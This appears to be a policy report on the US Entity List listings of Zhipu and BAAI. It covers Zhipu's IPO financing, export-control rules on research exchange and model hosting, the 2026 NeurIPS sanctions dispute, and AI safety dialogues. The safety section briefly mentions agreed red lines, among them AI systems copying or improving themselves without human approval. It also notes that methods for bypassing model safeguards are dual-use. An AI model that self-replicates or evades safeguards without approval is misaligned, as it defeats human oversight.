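Zhipu's initial public offering in January 2026 raised about HK$4.3 billion (US$560 million) before costs, and the company set aside 70 percent of the net proceeds for model research. In July it planned to sell another 19.8 million shares at HK$1,588 each, nearly 14 times the offering price, to raise HK$31.4 billion (about US$4 billion), according to Webull's *Knowledge Atlas Technology plans placement of 19,780,000 new H shares* (2026). By September Zhipu had raised about US$5 billion. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was RMB 954 million, five times the figure a year earlier.

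Investors were willing to finance Zhipu even though it was on the Entity List. Zhipu needed a licence to buy advanced American chips, but it could spend the money on Chinese chips and rented computing power.

City governments supplied only a small part of the total. Beijing's three funds had invested RMB 1 billion before the listing. In March 2025, two months after the listing, Zhipu announced new investments from state-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, together worth about RMB 1.8 billion (US$250 million). These were probably not a rescue, because Beijing and Tianjin had already invested in 2024 and Chinese cities were competing to attract AI companies whether or not Washington listed them.

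The July share sale was about 16 times as large as those three investments. Zhipu offered the shares privately to at least six professional or institutional investors and expected none of them to become a substantial shareholder. Some could have been city funds, but they would not have been subsidising Zhipu, because the price was 13 percent below that day's close.

Cities can also support a company by buying from it. In 2022 a Beijing city agency responsible for science policy paid Zhipu RMB 6.5 million, 11 percent of its revenue that year. No government agency was among Zhipu's five largest customers in 2023, 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the company's growth in those years did not depend on a single large contract with a city.

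### BAAI since its listing

BAAI has no shareholders and does not have to publish accounts like Zhipu's, so the effect on its finances is much harder to judge. It is unclear whether the city has raised BAAI's budget to make up for lost access to American goods.

BAAI has continued its research. In June 2025, less than three months after the listing, it presented a group of models called Wujie, including RoboBrain 2.0, which helps robots plan and carry out tasks. In October it released Emu3.5, which works with both text and images. These models are much smaller than Zhipu's flagships and need less computing power, so BAAI could probably keep developing them even if it had trouble getting new hardware.

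BAAI's software for Chinese chips may matter more than its models. Developers write most AI software for Nvidia's chips, and adapting it to each Chinese alternative takes time. BAAI leads the development of FlagOS, a set of open-source tools meant to let the same model run on chips from different manufacturers. If FlagOS works well, it will make Chinese chips more useful to every developer in China, including Zhipu. BAAI began this work before BIS added it to the Entity List, so the general chip controls are a more likely motive than the listing.

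### Why growth is weak evidence

Zhipu's growth shows that the listing did not cripple the company, but the listing may still have slowed it. Measuring the effect would require knowing how Zhipu would have done without the listing. Demand was rising quickly anyway. Frost & Sullivan expected the Chinese market for large language models to grow by about 64 percent a year from 2024 to 2030. A company can grow fast in such a market and still lose customers because it lacks computing capacity or pays too much for it.

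The American hardware that Zhipu bought by August 2023 kept working after the company was listed in January 2025, as did the chips in its suppliers' data centres. The listing makes it harder to replace or expand this equipment, so its effect should grow as the equipment ages, unless Chinese chips improve quickly enough to compensate.

A better test would compare Zhipu with unlisted Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which face the same chip controls but can buy ordinary American goods. If Zhipu paid more for similar computing, or released models more slowly with similar funding, the listing would be a plausible cause. The comparison would still be imperfect, because BIS may have chosen Zhipu for its prominence and government contacts, which also helped it raise money and find customers.

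## Effects on research exchange, open models and safety talks

An American scientist can read Zhipu's papers, run its open models and speak at BAAI's annual conference without a licence. The listings restrict what people supply to the two bodies, and US export rules do not cover publicly available research. But it can be hard to tell whether research counts as public, and some researchers avoid contact that the law allows.

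### What needs a licence

| Contact with Zhipu or BAAI | Provision of the EAR | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, reviewing or publishing papers | § 734.7, published information | No |
| Joint research | § 734.8, fundamental research | No for results meant for publication; yes for unpublished US technology that a partner brings to the project |
| Downloading or hosting open-weight models | § 734.7 | No |
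| Supplying commercial software | § 744.11, Entity List requirements | Yes |
| Supplying cloud services | § 734.5, the few activities (as opposed to items) that the EAR covers | Usually no for the service itself |
| Speaking at an open conference | § 734.7 | No |
| Discussing AI safety | § 734.3(b)(3), information outside the EAR | No for policy and published research; possibly for unpublished technical methods |

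Part 734 of BIS's EAR exempts "published" information, which is information the public can get and pass on freely. Posting information online counts as publishing it. The exemption also covers an unpublished manuscript, as long as the author intends to release it if a journal or conference accepts it. A Stanford researcher can therefore send a draft to a co-author at BAAI, and a Zhipu employee can review it.

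According to BIS, a collaboration limited to fundamental research "cannot be subject to the Entity List's licensing requirements". Fundamental research is work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and for which they have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. The exemption covers only what the project produces, so an American laboratory needs a licence to send BAAI its own unpublished code at the start. If the partners later decide to keep some of the results secret, those results lose the exemption.

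A researcher in the United States who shows a visiting BAAI colleague unpublished source code may need an export licence, because sharing controlled code with a foreign national can count as exporting it even if nothing leaves the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls this a "deemed export".

It can also be unclear who works for a listed body. BAAI's scholars have worked there part-time while holding jobs at universities such as Peking and Tsinghua, and Zhipu's founders include a Tsinghua professor. An American who shares unpublished code with a Peking University professor may also be sharing it with BAAI, so a university's compliance office has reason to worry about far more people than the listings cover.

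Under the EAR, a company that lets BAAI download its commercial software is exporting an item and needs a licence. Cloud computing is mostly a service, which the Entity List does not restrict, although the November 2026 rule may require a licence for the chips in the data centre. Americans also face restrictions on helping certain foreign military-intelligence users, whether or not BIS has listed them.

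BIS tells American companies that they may deal with listed bodies, but it considers "transactions of any nature" with them a red flag that calls for extra checks. A small university office may find it easier to turn down a project than to work out which parts are exempt.

### Foreign use of GLM and BAAI models

American companies have been less cautious about the models themselves. Cerebras, a Californian chip maker, began offering Zhipu's GLM-4.6 on its cloud in late 2025, and Amazon added GLM-4.7 to Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, in early 2026. Cloudflare, which runs a large network of data centres, kept offering BAAI's BGE models after BAAI was listed. These small models help software search text by meaning rather than by exact words. Hugging Face, the main American site for sharing models, distributes work from both Zhipu and BAAI.

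Downloading Zhipu's open models is legal for two reasons. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-4.5 and its successors under licences that let anyone copy and redistribute them, so they count as published. A download also brings software from the listed body to the user, while the Entity List controls what is sent to listed bodies. BIS confirms that a listing does not prohibit purchases from the listed party, though anyone buying American goods from that party should check that it obtained them legally.

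Using Zhipu's own online service carries more risk. A programmer who asks it to fix a file sends the file to Zhipu, and unpublished American source code is subject to the EAR. If the server belongs to a listed Zhipu company, sending the code could be an export that needs a licence, though sending a question about history or cooking would not be. American businesses therefore have a legal reason to use a copy of GLM hosted by Amazon or Cerebras instead, which may earn Zhipu nothing.

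American hosts also have to be careful about what they send back to Zhipu. If Cerebras writes code that makes GLM run faster, it can publish the code for anyone, including Zhipu, to use, but it would need a licence to send the same code to Zhipu privately. The listing therefore gives American companies a reason to publish their code, which is an odd result for a measure meant to keep American technology from the Chinese military.

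These cases show that large American companies with good lawyers consider the models safe to host, but not how many banks, universities or government contractors chose another model because of the Entity List.

### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI research conference, briefly announced a ban on far more Chinese institutions than US law required. The mistake concerned Treasury sanctions rather than the Entity List, but it shows how easily an organisation can exclude researchers by misreading a list.

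On 23 March, the California-based foundation that runs NeurIPS published its handbook for the 2026 conference. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* says the tool covers more restrictions than NeurIPS has to follow. In earlier years the conference had barred only SDNs, the people and bodies with whom Americans may not deal at all.

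On 25 March, the China Computer Federation, the main professional society for Chinese computer scientists, urged researchers in its field to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. It also threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, according to Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026). The next day Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced, also in protest, that she would not review for the conference that year.

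On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a national body that funds researchers' travel, stopped accepting applications to attend NeurIPS. CAST also said in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer count papers from the 2026 conference as representative achievements in applications for its own projects. It still allowed Chinese scientific societies to evaluate the papers and credit their authors.

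NeurIPS apologised and reversed the policy soon after CAST's announcement, as Baptista reported for Reuters. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. This is plausible because the new rule went beyond the conference's past practice, but the boycott probably sped up the reversal. Chinese institutions had considerable leverage. In 2025 they presented more NeurIPS papers than American institutions did, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis reported by The Wire China.

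The final rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) and people the conference reasonably believes represent or are affiliated with one. Being on the Entity List therefore does not exclude Zhipu or BAAI. NeurIPS originally linked to a Treasury search tool, which probably would not have flagged them on that ground either, because it does not search the Commerce Department's Entity List. The tool did cover other Chinese AI companies, including Megvii and CloudWalk.

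Many readers could not have worked out the difference between the lists from the coverage. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's page wrongly described Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and the chip maker SMIC as SDNs. NeurIPS made a smaller mistake when its corrected rule placed the sanctions office in the State Department. The difference is familiar enough that Harvard's *Program and Events FAQ* (2025) explains it to people who organise university events.

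### After the reversal

CAST did not withdraw its penalty after the apology, and by April Chinese institutions were a greater threat to Chinese participation than American law was. That month, a Chinese scientist who had helped run past NeurIPS reviews told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Chinese scientific bodies had also begun asking the organisers of domestic AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

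The boycott was only partial. Shortly before the conference was due to open in Sydney on 6 December, a Peking University researcher was still one of its tutorial chairs, and someone from Ant Group, a Zhipu investor, was helping to run its datasets track, according to NeurIPS (2026). In August, NeurIPS (2026) reported that the conference had received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than in 2025, though that total does not show how many came from China.

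The share of Chinese papers would be a better measure. At the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2026, Chinese institutions accounted for about 40 percent of author affiliations on poster papers and 30 percent on the more selective oral papers, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026). Researchers had submitted those papers before the dispute. A much lower Chinese share in Sydney would suggest that the boycott had worked, though changes in the number of papers from other countries could also affect the share.

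Joint AI research between the US and China began to decline more than five years before BIS listed Zhipu. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that it peaked in 2019. American scientists blamed visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a US programme against economic espionage that ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage.

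The listings may still have made people more nervous. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said colleagues worried about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities". An open talk on published work needs no licence, even at BAAI. A professor at an American public university said "everyone tends to overreact" to stay safe. Neither blamed the Zhipu or BAAI listing in particular, and the effect of the listings would be hard to separate from the general fear of dealing with China.

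### Safety talks and commitments

Both organizations took part in international work on AI safety before BIS listed them. In March 2024 BAAI hosted the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. The participants, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed their statement.

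The dialogues continued after the listings. Hinton and other Western scientists attended the fourth in Shanghai in July 2025. BAAI did not host it, but the third meeting had already moved to Venice in September 2024, so this is not evidence that the listing pushed BAAI out.

BAAI's conference continued to attract foreign speakers. Aditya Ramesh, who led OpenAI's work on the video model Sora, spoke in June 2024. Bengio and Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, gave keynotes a year later, ten weeks after the listing. Both work in Canada, so their talks are better evidence that BAAI was still respected abroad than that American companies were still comfortable sending people. Speaker lists also omit anyone who declined an invitation.

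Zhipu's record on safety is weaker. In May 2024 it was the only company from mainland China among the 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a government summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would identify severe risks from its models and at what point it would refuse to develop or release a model. Zhipu did not publish its framework by the deadline, the Paris summit in February 2025.

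The listing is a poor excuse for Zhipu's failure to publish its safety framework on time. BIS listed the company less than a month before the deadline, when Zhipu had already had eight months to work on the framework. It needed no American goods to write the framework and no licence to publish it. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Zhipu an F in its July 2025 safety index and a D that December. The grades suggest that the listing did not stop Zhipu from improving, but also that the commitment it signed in Seoul had little effect.

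The listings could do more harm to technical safety work than to meetings. General discussion of risks and red lines is outside the EAR, which covers "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, make or use a product. But a laboratory that wanted to give Zhipu an unpublished tool for detecting dangerous behaviour in a model would probably need a licence. It could avoid this by publishing the tool, but some safety information is dangerous to publish. For example, a detailed method for getting past a model's safeguards would help its developer fix them, but publishing it would also help other people get past them.

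### Weighing the cost

Within days of its listing, BAAI said the decision had damaged open cooperation in AI worldwide, though it was too early to measure any damage. The better argument for its position is about safety. Zhipu builds some of the world's most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, so people outside China have a direct interest in how safe they are. American specialists who could help make them safer now have to consider whether their help needs a licence.

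BIS has published no evidence that Zhipu or BAAI supplied the Chinese military. If it had shown this, supporters of the listings would have a strong argument that keeping American hardware from a military supplier is worth some lost cooperation, particularly when most scientific contact remains legal. That argument would still apply better to servers than to research, because the Chinese military can use published papers and open models whether or not American professors speak in Beijing.

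The evidence so far supports a narrower complaint than BAAI's. The listings have not closed the main public channels, since foreign companies host the models and scientists still meet. The most likely losses are private technical exchanges and projects that nobody proposed because the paperwork looked too risky, and these are the hardest to count.

BIS could reduce those losses without removing either body from the list. It sets licence requirements separately for each entry, and some apply only to certain items. It could, for instance, exempt software for testing the safety of AI models while still requiring a licence for chips and servers. An exemption would need careful wording, since a tool that finds a model's weaknesses can also help developers make the model more capable.
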